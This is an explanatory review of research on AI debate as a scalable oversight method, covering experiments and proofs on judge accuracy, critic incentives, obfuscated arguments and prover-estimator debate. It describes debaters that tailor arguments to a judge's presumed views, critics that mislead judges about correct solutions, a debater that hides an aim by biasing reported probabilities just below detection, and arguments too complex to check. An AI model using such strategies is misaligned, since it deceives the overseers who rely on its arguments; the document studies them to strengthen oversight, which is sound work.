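### Do models argue better for what they believe?

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested both the choice of side and the central claim. They point out that a debater with the wrong answer isn't lying if it believes that answer, and may then argue as well as its opponent. They therefore used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, where they could separate belief from an answer key. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) about 300 of these questions, repeating each five times and then rewording it. They took a stable answer as the model's belief and kept the 145 questions that all four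 models answered consistently.

Four models each chose a side to debate after reading a description of the judge as a person whose character suggested the opposite view to their own. All four often argued for the view they expected the judge to hold instead of their own, which they rarely did without the description. Switching sides didn't necessarily help them win, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wasn't given that character and was instructed to be objective. But the result shows that letting a model choose its side does little to keep it honest when it expects the judge to favor the other one.

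Each model spoke three times per debate, with about 200 words per turn. Every pair of models met on every question, and in the format where both sides spoke at once, each model defended both positions. Carro and colleagues calculated two chess-style ratings for each model, one for debates where it defended its own belief and one for debates where it argued against it. All four models had a higher rating when they argued for what they believed. Overall, o3 was the most persuasive at +110.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash the least at −88.3.

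Carro and colleagues say the higher ratings support the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. It chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were arguing, and the researchers conclude that its prior beliefs probably played a substantial part. The four debaters also tended to agree with one another, such as by putting the law above a promise. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, leaned the same way, models would win more often when defending their own beliefs, even if they argued no better for them.

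A second test fits this explanation. GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt that this idea, which comes from human psychology, applies to AI. The models' advantage when arguing for their own beliefs therefore did not come from arguments that looked better to an outside reader.

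The study therefore gives weak support to the central claim. It measured belief, and a model can believe something false. It also didn't train any of the models on the verdicts. Such training gives a debater practice at arguing for whatever wins, including positions it doesn't hold, and Carro and colleagues cite research showing that people find lying easier with practice.

### A critic that earns reward only for rejection

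In the game that Kenton and colleagues use, the critic earns reward only when the judge rejects a solution, so it gains both by exposing wrong solutions and by misleading the judge about correct ones. Training the critic therefore tends to lower both a and f, the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions, and the proposer's incentive depends on which falls further. If the judge finds real mistakes more convincing than invented ones, f falls further and the gap grows. If alarming language works equally well against every solution, the critic earns its reward without helping the proposer learn.

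A critic that wins too often can also leave little reward for being correct. If the judge accepts only 4% of correct answers, being correct raises an answer's chance of acceptance by at most four percentage points. In early runs without a word limit on critiques, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic win on almost every problem.

One attempted remedy was to tell the critic to be an "honest broker" that confirms correct solutions and objects only to serious flaws. This changes the critic's behavior at first, but the critic still gets less reward whenever it admits that a solution is correct, so training works against the instruction.

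Rewarding debaters directly for honesty would require a way to recognise it. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but then the two could gain by agreeing on the same lie. They preferred to tell the judge to punish any debater whose opponent shows that it is misleading, even if the verdict then fails to answer the question. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes this as a rule that judges automatically vote against a debater caught lying. If lies are easier to refute than truths, the best strategy under this rule is never to lie.

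Such a rule would make it risky for a critic to invent a flaw, but it could also raise f. If the critic attacks a wrong solution for a mistake it doesn't contain and the proposer exposes the false accusation, the wrong solution wins.

### The last word

A debater who speaks last can make claims that nobody will answer. In the digit experiment, when the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest player won 81.5% of six-pixel games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. When the liar had to name its digit in advance, the honest player won 90.4% and 87.4%. This requirement helped the honest player and removed most of the advantage of moving last.

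Kovařík and Carey describe an extreme case in which the debate is about whether an odd number of switches are on. There are more switches than turns, all of them are on, and the judge expects any switch it hasn't seen to be off. Each switch revealed then reverses the judge's opinion. The last speaker can therefore win on either side, by revealing one more switch to change the verdict or mentioning something irrelevant to preserve it.

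Comparing the judge's confidence under both speaking orders can reveal errors without an answer key. If the judge is 40% confident in an answer with one order and 70% confident with the other, at least one of those figures must be off by 15 percentage points or more. A large gap therefore suggests that the debate isn't tracking the truth, but a small gap is much weaker evidence that it is, because the judge may be equally wrong in both orders.

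When the models spoke in turn, Carro and colleagues found that the judge favoured the second speaker by far more than chance would explain in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that the truth's advantage did not differ significantly between debates with alternating and simultaneous speeches. The results may differ because Sudhir and colleagues' judge could check the arithmetic, while a judge of moral dilemmas has less that it can check.

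Irving and colleagues suggest letting both debaters speak at once, or playing two debates with the order reversed and judging them together. Neither works for a proposer and a critic, because the critic has nothing to criticise until the proposer has written a solution. They also suggest a handicap, like the extra points that Go gives the second player. The handicap would have to change which answers the judge accepts, because training subtracts each role's average reward and would cancel out a fixed bonus for the proposer.

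A rebuttal gives the proposer the last word. This makes the judge more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so it improves the incentive only if acceptance of right answers rises more than acceptance of wrong ones. A proposer that is falsely accused can point to its actual working, while one that is rightly accused has to invent something new. Whether the judge notices the difference depends on whether a lie is harder to defend than the truth.

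### When the right answer wins but the debater has another aim

Even if truth always wins, a debater can choose among many true arguments. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that the debater can use this choice to pursue a hidden aim. In their example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. A debater that also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can choose evidence that suggests neglect. It wins with a correct answer and accurate statements, so checking the verdict would not reveal the hidden aim.

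They prove a version of this for the game in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, where the debaters argue about a long computation with random steps. At each step, one debater reports the probability that the next bit is 1. If its opponent challenges the report, the judge checks it by sampling. Because samples vary, the judge has to tolerate small errors. A debater can therefore add a tiny amount Δ to every report if a hidden fact is true and subtract it if the fact is false.

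Its chance of winning hardly changes as long as Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is a number that grows with the computation's sensitivity to small errors. The information that the record reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until nothing is left to reveal. Similarly, the smaller a coin's bias, the more tosses it takes to notice. In the least sensitive case the theorem covers, d is 150, so Δ must stay below 1/2,400. At that limit, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. This is only a rough guide because the theorem leaves out constant factors, but it suggests that the leak matters mainly in very long records.

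Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over the last W steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in this average, while a steady bias remains. The challenge catches any steady bias of at least 1/(d√W), so a window of 256 steps is enough to catch a bias of 1/(16d). Catching a bias half that size requires a window four times as long, and longer windows mean more work for the judge. The guarantee covers only this way of leaking information.

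The proof assumes an honest opponent, a hidden fact that is uncertain beforehand, and steps whose probabilities all lie between 0.01 and 0.99. It involves no language models, and people may infer far more or far less from the choice of evidence than the mathematics suggests. It also assumes that the debater already has a hidden aim. If two arguments are equally likely to win, training on the verdicts creates no pressure either to favor the one that serves such an aim or to remove the aim.

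## Can a dishonest debater win with an argument too complex to check?

In the prime-counting debate, the critic could always tell which half of a false count to challenge. On harder questions, a debater may know that its opponent's conclusion is wrong without being able to find the mistake. A dishonest debater could then win with an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate can settle extremely hard questions, but their proof assumes that debaters can find any flaw.

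### What perfect debaters could show a weak judge

The proof comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they require. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Polynomial time is the usual rough definition of a practical computation. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical system for an astronomical number of steps. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

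The judge gains this power from the debaters' turns. On its own, it can decide only the problems it can solve. If one debater may show it evidence, such as a filled-in sudoku, it can also decide problems whose solutions are easy to check. If an opponent may reply, the judge can decide whether some opening survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another move or reply to consider, and if the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

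The splitting used to count primes also works for a long computation. In an invented example, the computation starts with 7, and each step multiplies by 3 and keeps the last two digits. After eight steps the result is 27, but the proposer claims 37. The proposer has to state the value after the fourth step, and the critic chooses which half to split next.

| Split | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
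| 1 | 7 becomes 67 in four steps (true) | 67 becomes 37 in four steps (false) |
| 2 | 67 becomes 3 in two steps (true) | 3 becomes 37 in two steps (false) |
| 3 | 3 becomes 9 in one step (true) | 9 becomes 37 in one step (false) |

The critic chooses the second half each time. The judge then multiplies 9 by 3, gets 27 and rules against the proposer. A computation of about a million steps would need only 20 splits.

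But the critic must run the computation itself to identify which half is false. No real debater could carry out the roughly 10³⁰ steps that a debate with 100 splits would cover. The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues describe it only as an analogy.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people on physics questions, under rules based on the 2018 proposal. Barnes and Christiano found remedies for several simpler tricks. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous claim and later choose whichever meaning suited it. To prevent this, their rules for AI debaters include cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued. They found no remedy for the problem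 they called obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but only a few of its many steps are false, and neither debater knows which.

One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but there is no known way to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can prove that at least one of these statements is false, but it can't say which. If it could, it could find a factor by repeatedly splitting the range that contains one. Splitting the range more finely from the start doesn't help, since nearly every small range contains no factor.

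Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor is no evidence that there isn't one. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this with more subclaims. The debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, but if its answer is wrong, it will soon rely on several false ones that sound reasonable.

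Honest arguments on the same questions were also long. Two had around 30 claims each, even with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between probabilities of 96% and nearly 100%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

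Arguments too complex to check break the incentive to be honest because correct and obfuscated ones look much the same to the judge. A dishonest critic can claim that a long, correct argument must contain a flaw somewhere, and an honest critic facing an obfuscated argument can do no better than make the same claim. A judge who accepts such arguments rewards obfuscation, and one who rejects them punishes honest proposers whose case is complicated. Either way, right answers win no more often than the best wrong ones.

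Random checks work only on small arguments. If every claim splits into ten for six rounds, there are a million final claims. If one of them is false, a critic that guesses at each split exposes the liar in about one debate in a million, so the liar would almost never lose during training. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough to search or robust enough to hold up unless it has many flaws. They believe this excludes many important decisions. Experts often can't turn what they know from experience into a short series of steps that a layperson could check.

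### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* prevents obfuscation by making the proposer write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The critic names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The game is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

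A liar can't hide a flaw in this game because the critic can go through the steps one by one, which takes about as long as writing them. A liar who claimed that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no factors would have to write out a check of every possible factor and would never finish. Cross-examination makes lying even harder, since separate copies of a debater have to give consistent answers without seeing the rest of the debate.

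The steps can include matters of opinion. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the proposer reviews the published studies. It leaves out one study because of a flaw in the methods and estimates that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If the critic objects, human raters look at only that study. The proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. Otherwise, the critic wins.

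The number of ratings is constant but large. With the constants in the published protocol, and an outcome that changes no faster than the individual judgments do, the judge would collect about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Proofs of this kind rarely have constants chosen to be small, and a practical version of the protocol would have a weaker guarantee.

The bigger limitation is that a complete argument in human terms must exist and be short enough to write down. For a large piece of software, the proposer would have to explain how and why every part works, even though a critic might need to dispute only one line. The original game let debaters go straight to that line. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover and no opponent.

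### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the shortcut without letting the liar hide. The proposer, here called the prover, still breaks its claim into subclaims. Its opponent no longer has to find the false one. This opponent, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the prover has to show that a probability is wrong. The game runs as follows:

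1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover receives a small starting reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover calls the estimator's probability too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
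4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the claim above them then holds. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs the other way.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw.

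The prover's reward in each round is

reward = w × s × (z − p),

where p is the estimator's earlier probability and z is 1 if the claim holds in the draw and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's call, s, is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight w grows from round to round. The estimator receives the opposite of everything the prover receives, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose an obfuscated argument rests a false claim on ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 0.9, since exactly one of them is false. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover earns nothing in step 4. The prover then picks a subclaim and says 0.9 is too low. If a person checks that subclaim, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Its average gain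 is zero, even though the estimator hasn't found the flaw.

The prover could gain an advantage only by recognising subclaims for which the estimator's probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with only moderately more computing power than the prover can prevent this, because it can use the prover's own abilities to find and correct these errors.

### Why the argument has to be stable

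The same numbers can also be a problem for an honest prover. Suppose the main claim and all ten subclaims are true, and the estimator again gives a probability of 0 for the claim and 0.9 for each subclaim. These probabilities are still consistent with each other. The honest prover can gain only 0.1 when a person confirms a subclaim, and with another layer of ten it could gain only 0.01. The estimator therefore loses very little as it moves from a completely wrong probability to a nearly correct one.

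Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the argument's breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable. This means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrongly marked, the main claim has at most a probability ρ × ε of coming out wrong. In the example, an error rate of 0.1 per subclaim is enough to make the main claim wrong every time, so ρ is 10. If every step of an argument is essential, ρ equals the number of steps.

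Arguments from accumulated evidence can do much better. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. The claim fails only if at least two of the eight are overturned. If two chosen at random are wrong, each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. It is also 4 for 1,200 studies with the same proportions. In software, a prover could supply many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one of them wouldn't defeat the whole argument.

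The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round to match, so if the estimator starts with a false probability and drifts towards the truth, the honest prover's later gains outweigh its earlier losses. An honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the depth of the argument. A prover that answers correctly only 80% of the time can earn no more than about 80% of that against a good estimator. Developers could therefore judge from the prover's average reward whether training had worked, without an answer key. However, the guaranteed reward is small, at 1/4,096 when ρ = 4 and d = 5.

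That is still a large improvement on guessing. Leaving out constant factors, training would need about 4⁵ = 1,024 debates to get a useful signal. If each claim has twelve subclaims and the critic picks among them at random, training would need about 12⁵, or 250,000. But the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims, and the bound on its computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 69 billion for twelve. The theory therefore suits claims with only a few subclaims, even though the reduction in debates is greatest when there are many.

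A prover without a stable argument loses even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because the game can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Requiring a stable argument is a serious restriction in mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof, and they suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to proof-checking software. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters on mathematics problems, so the guarantee would have little bearing on that experiment even if they had used this game.

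The theorem also requires the honest prover to know the answer to every subclaim it might have to defend. Three of the co-authors found an error in an early version's definition of stability and corrected it in a revision dated July 2026. The proof builds a good estimator step by step, but it needs the true answers at every step, so it shows that such an estimator exists but not that training would produce one.

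### An attempt to train the two players

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator were separate copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge.

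Training updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch. This follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice that the estimator should adapt to the current prover before the prover changes again. The prover learned by GRPO, with a penalty for moving away from its starting version. Training moved the estimator's probabilities closer to the stronger models' verdicts on the subclaims, without using the game's payoffs.

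Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 0.6 with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its measured distance from its starting version stayed almost flat. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, as the estimator's errors still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator answered close to 50% every time, although it was given the passage.

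The abstract instead says that the agents settle into strategies that "exploit estimator weaknesses" or into uninformative play. Uninformative play fits the results, but a prover that has barely changed can't have learned to exploit anything. Guan and Hou also attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, rather than to scale alone. The limitations they list suggest simpler causes, including small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts. Training ran for up to 100 batches, so the smallest prover received at most 20 updates.

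The experiment provides very little evidence about obfuscation, because Guan and Hou didn't measure it and their provers could hardly write a coherent argument, let alone one with a well-hidden flaw. It does show that the theorem's assumptions are hard to meet. Small models don't produce stable arguments or sensible probabilities just because the rules would reward them, and training can't reinforce good play that almost never happens. The larger training runs with a proposer and a critic used simpler rules and more capable models.

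### Can debaters find the winning strategy?

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study this gap between having a winning strategy and finding it. Their debaters start without knowing which arguments the judge accepts. For each question, the proposer gives an answer, both sides argue, and the judge returns a verdict, but nobody reveals the true answer. In this model the right answer always has a winning strategy, and they count how many wrong answers the proposer gives while looking for that strategy.

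One of their examples has one question with two possible answers, and two arguments the proposer can use. The strong argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever the critic replies, but with the weak one, the verdict depends on the critic's reply. A proposer that chooses at random has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the critic agrees with that answer, the proposer wins every round and never corrects it. If the critic always opposes the answer, the proposer loses, tries something else, and loses only 1.5 rounds on average before it finds the right combination.

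Both critics are equally good when judged by their worst case, a standard measure, because any critic can lose every round to a proposer that is always right and uses the strong argument. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses that the critic could have avoided, known as its regret. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the proposer's regret plus the critic's. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 debates the proposer is right and its argument can't be beaten. If the critic loses 940 debates, its regret is 40. The proposer loses the other 60, all of which it could have avoided by playing perfectly, so at most 100 answers are wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning already rewards a critic for winning whenever it can, so it would probably not leave the critic as passive as in the example.

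Debaters that oppose each other can also do worse than debaters that cooperate. In another example, the argument that leads the judge to the right verdict changes unpredictably from question to question, so a proposer with the right answer loses half its debates to a capable critic. Opposing debaters that minimise their worst-case regret may then give wrong answers half the time, whereas cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters already share the aim of giving correct answers, which debate training is supposed to produce using only the judge's verdicts as reward.

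Their results on judge errors apply even to debaters with that aim. In learning from labelled examples, if a few labels are wrong, the learner's error rate can fall to roughly the share of wrong labels. Debaters may never do that well. Let m be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic cooperating debaters would make in the worst case with a perfect judge. If the judge errs in k rounds, debaters on some problems must make a number of mistakes proportional to k × m. In one example, debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. Once the judge errs, every strategy gives at least 1.5 wrong answers on average for each wrong verdict. The judge in that example errs in random rounds, but trained debaters can learn to provoke errors.

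## Do judges decide better when debaters are trained to win?

When researchers assign each debater an answer to defend, one side is always right, so the judge's accuracy is the share of debates that the right side wins. Training raises accuracy only if it helps the right side more than the wrong side. The first attempt to train debaters didn't raise accuracy, and studies that imitated training gave mixed results. Arnesen, Rein and Michael then found a small rise in 2024.

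### Trained debaters, but no better verdicts

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 on QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Guan and Hou later used. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge could not. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, because models in Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed to engage with each other. A program checked every quotation against the passage, and the judge was told to trust only those that matched. Reinforcement learning rewarded each debater according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer. The judge also learned from the correct answers during training.

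Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures average over weak and strong debaters, so the improvement seems to come from training the judge. The debaters got better at winning, but Radhakrishnan found no strong link between their strength and the judge's accuracy, and suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough. A mismatch between the two debaters mattered much more, since a strong debater arguing for the wrong answer could often beat a weak opponent.

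### Picking the most persuasive of several arguments

Best-of-N sampling can stand in for training and takes less compute. The model writes N arguments, and a second model picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used it with N = 16 on the same kind of reading question, again hiding the story from the judge. GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters, and both models and people judged.

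| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also built 20 debaters of varying strength and ran a tournament between them. The more persuasive a debater was, the more it gained from having the right answer, and the more accurate the judge was when two copies of it debated. With consultants, who argue without an opponent, the judge became less accurate as persuasiveness increased. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models, which earlier training had pushed towards honesty, already argued well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so selecting for persuasiveness had more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers, and consultants faced no opponent who could object to them.

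Part of the contrast comes from a gullible judge. Arnesen and colleagues point out that it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. The consultants were wrong in half of the cases, so a judge that agrees this often can be right at most 60% of the time, regardless of the arguments.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges ranged from a much weaker model to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy throughout. On the reading tasks, it also passed the harder test of beating a judge that answered alone, except with the weakest judge. On text questions where the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate clearly helped only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5, and it made Gemini 1.5 Pro a less accurate judge.

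In that study, judges were slightly more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, mostly on the reading tasks. Choosing the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating but did not make the judge noticeably more accurate, which the researchers called a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. But best-of-N selection is only a rough guide to training, because it chooses among arguments the model already writes, while training can gradually produce arguments the original model would almost never have written.

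### A small rise in accuracy

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear gain from training itself. Their debaters were copies of an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that could read an entire story of more than 10,000 tokens. One defended the right answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that people had found most tempting. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, and a program marked any quotation that was not genuine.

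Before training the debaters, the researchers fine-tuned the judge on 1,611 transcripts of earlier debates and consultancies, along with people's verdicts on them. They did this partly to make the comparison with consultancy fairer. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo sided with an untrained consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was wrong in half of the cases. The judge was not trained further after this, so it never learned from the new debaters' transcripts.

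The debaters then trained for two rounds of self-play with the modified form of DPO. As their implied win rate rose from 31% to 67%, the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points, even though the debaters' reward did not depend on which answers were correct.

Four points is a modest gain, equal to about 17 of the 433 questions. Arnesen and colleagues put the probability that chance alone would produce it at less than one in a million. Comparing two models on 433 questions could not give such a low figure, because a four-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors if the verdicts are independent. The calculation probably uses the trend across many checkpoints. Each method also had only one training run, so it is unclear how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

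Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive. The judge accepted the first version's answer 36% of the time and the final version's about half the time, but its accuracy showed no upward trend. Accuracy averaged 68% over the consultants' training. If it was 68% at both ends, the win rates imply the following:

| | Right answers accepted (a) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Difference |
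|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant before self-play | 54% | 18% | 36 points |
| Consultant after self-play | 68% | 32% | 36 points |

On these figures, the consultant became more convincing by the same amount whether its answer was right or wrong, so its incentive to be right did not change. In a debate with assigned sides, each extra point of judge accuracy raises the right side's win rate by one point and lowers the wrong side's by one point, so the four-point gain widened the gap between them by eight points.

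### What three kinds of consultancy reveal

Debate differs from ordinary consultancy in several ways at once. The judge hears both sides, it can compare them directly, the debaters can reply to each other, and they have trained against an opponent. To separate these effects, Arnesen and colleagues tested their consultants in three formats:

- In single consultancy, the judge reads two speeches by one consultant for one answer.
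- In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer on separate occasions, and the researchers average its confidence.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's speeches.

Averaging helps because it cancels out the judge's tendency to trust consultants too readily, which benefits both consultants equally. Suppose A is the right answer. A consultant for A makes the judge 80% confident in A, and separately a consultant for B makes it 60% confident in B. The judge believes both consultants, so it is right once and wrong once. But 60% confidence in B means 40% confidence in A, so the average confidence in A is (80% + 40%)/2 = 60%, which favors the right answer.

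The researchers also divided the questions by difficulty. They asked the debating model, before its self-play training, which answer it would prefer to defend. It chose the right one on 66% of the questions, which they labelled easy, and the wrong one on the rest, which they labelled hard. These are the judge's accuracies, averaged over the checkpoints:

| Format | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
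| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate come from changes that don't require the two models to interact. Hearing a case for each answer adds four points, and reading the two cases side by side adds three more.

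The last two points are harder to interpret. Debaters can answer each other's speeches, but they were also trained differently, because the consultants in all three formats learned to persuade the judge without an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues separated the two effects by training another pair of models for games with only one turn. Nobody can reply in these games, so a debate looks exactly like a double consultancy to the judge, and the two differ only in how the models were trained.

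At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with the debater and the consultant. From halfway through training, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the lead over the final consultant was too small to rule out chance. Training against an opponent therefore seems to help even when nobody gets to reply. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates, so the replies apparently did not improve its accuracy.

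Debate beat double consultancy by only 0.3 points on easy questions but by 3.7 points on hard ones. This is encouraging because people want to use debate on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. Accuracy also rose with the debaters' skill on both kinds of question. But on the hard questions, the model would have defended the wrong answer if left to choose, so the right answer had a defender only because the researchers assigned one.

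### What the debaters learned

By the end of training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that figure varied so much that it was barely significant. The consultants also began to repeat themselves. In the final version, 98% of the material quoted in their second speech had already appeared in the first, even though they had been told to say something new.

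The judge could rely only on the quotations in a speech, because a program had checked them. A debater that quotes more shows the judge more of the story. It can still quote selectively, but its opponent will quote other passages from the same story. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that unsupported claims look weaker next to an argument with evidence. A consultant has no opponent to be compared with, so repeating its claims may be enough to persuade the judge.

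The researchers then tested the models with a second judge, GPT-4o, which had not been fine-tuned. If the models had learned tricks that worked only on the first judge, they should have done worse with the second. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so a version that did well with one almost always did well with the other. For the consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that much of what they had learned was specific to the judge used in training.

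The comparison is useful because it needs no answer key, so a developer could run it on any task. But it can't detect weaknesses that both judges share, and these two may well share some because both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. A correlation of 0.98 shows only that the judges ranked the debaters in nearly the same order, and both could have been rewarding the same bad habit.

### Why replies hardly mattered

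In this experiment, most of the benefit came from letting the judge compare two cases that could have been written separately. This fits poorly with the theory of Irving and colleagues, who expected debate to work because an honest debater can expose a lie, usually by replying to it.

In one debate between fully trained copies, the question was why the family in a science-fiction story is travelling together, and the two possible answers were to colonise new planets as missionaries or to make money. The first debater quoted a woman called Reba on building up a community, and the second quoted the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. In the second turn, each began by claiming that the other had misinterpreted its quotation. The debater arguing for money then cited the grandfather's complaint about the family's vehicle as further evidence, claiming that he regretted the investment. This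 exchange is of little use to a judge that can't read the story, because the judge can't tell which quotation is out of context.

Arnesen and colleagues leave open whether the debaters failed to refute each other or the judge failed to use good refutations. Earlier studies found signs of both problems. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that their human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak argument for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* includes a similar review of 12 logic questions that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, and often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. Better debaters would help with weak arguments but not with the judge's logical errors.

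Replies may also add little in the reading task. Both of these earlier studies found that extra rounds didn't improve accuracy. The second also notes that in Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges did better with the quotations alone than with the quotations and the arguments around them. If so, the debaters helped mainly by finding passages for a judge that couldn't read the text. The 96% increase in quoted words would then mean that training made them better at finding passages, but it would be weak evidence about whether training improves reasoning that a judge has to follow step by step.

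*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested replies on programming problems and logic puzzles where the judge could see everything, and also found that removing the later speeches made no measurable difference. But in this game the critic reads the proposer's solution before responding, so its first speech is already a refutation. It might name an input on which a program fails, for example, which the judge can then check. One good objection was enough, whereas in Arnesen and colleagues' one-turn debates neither debater had seen the other's argument, so neither could object to it.

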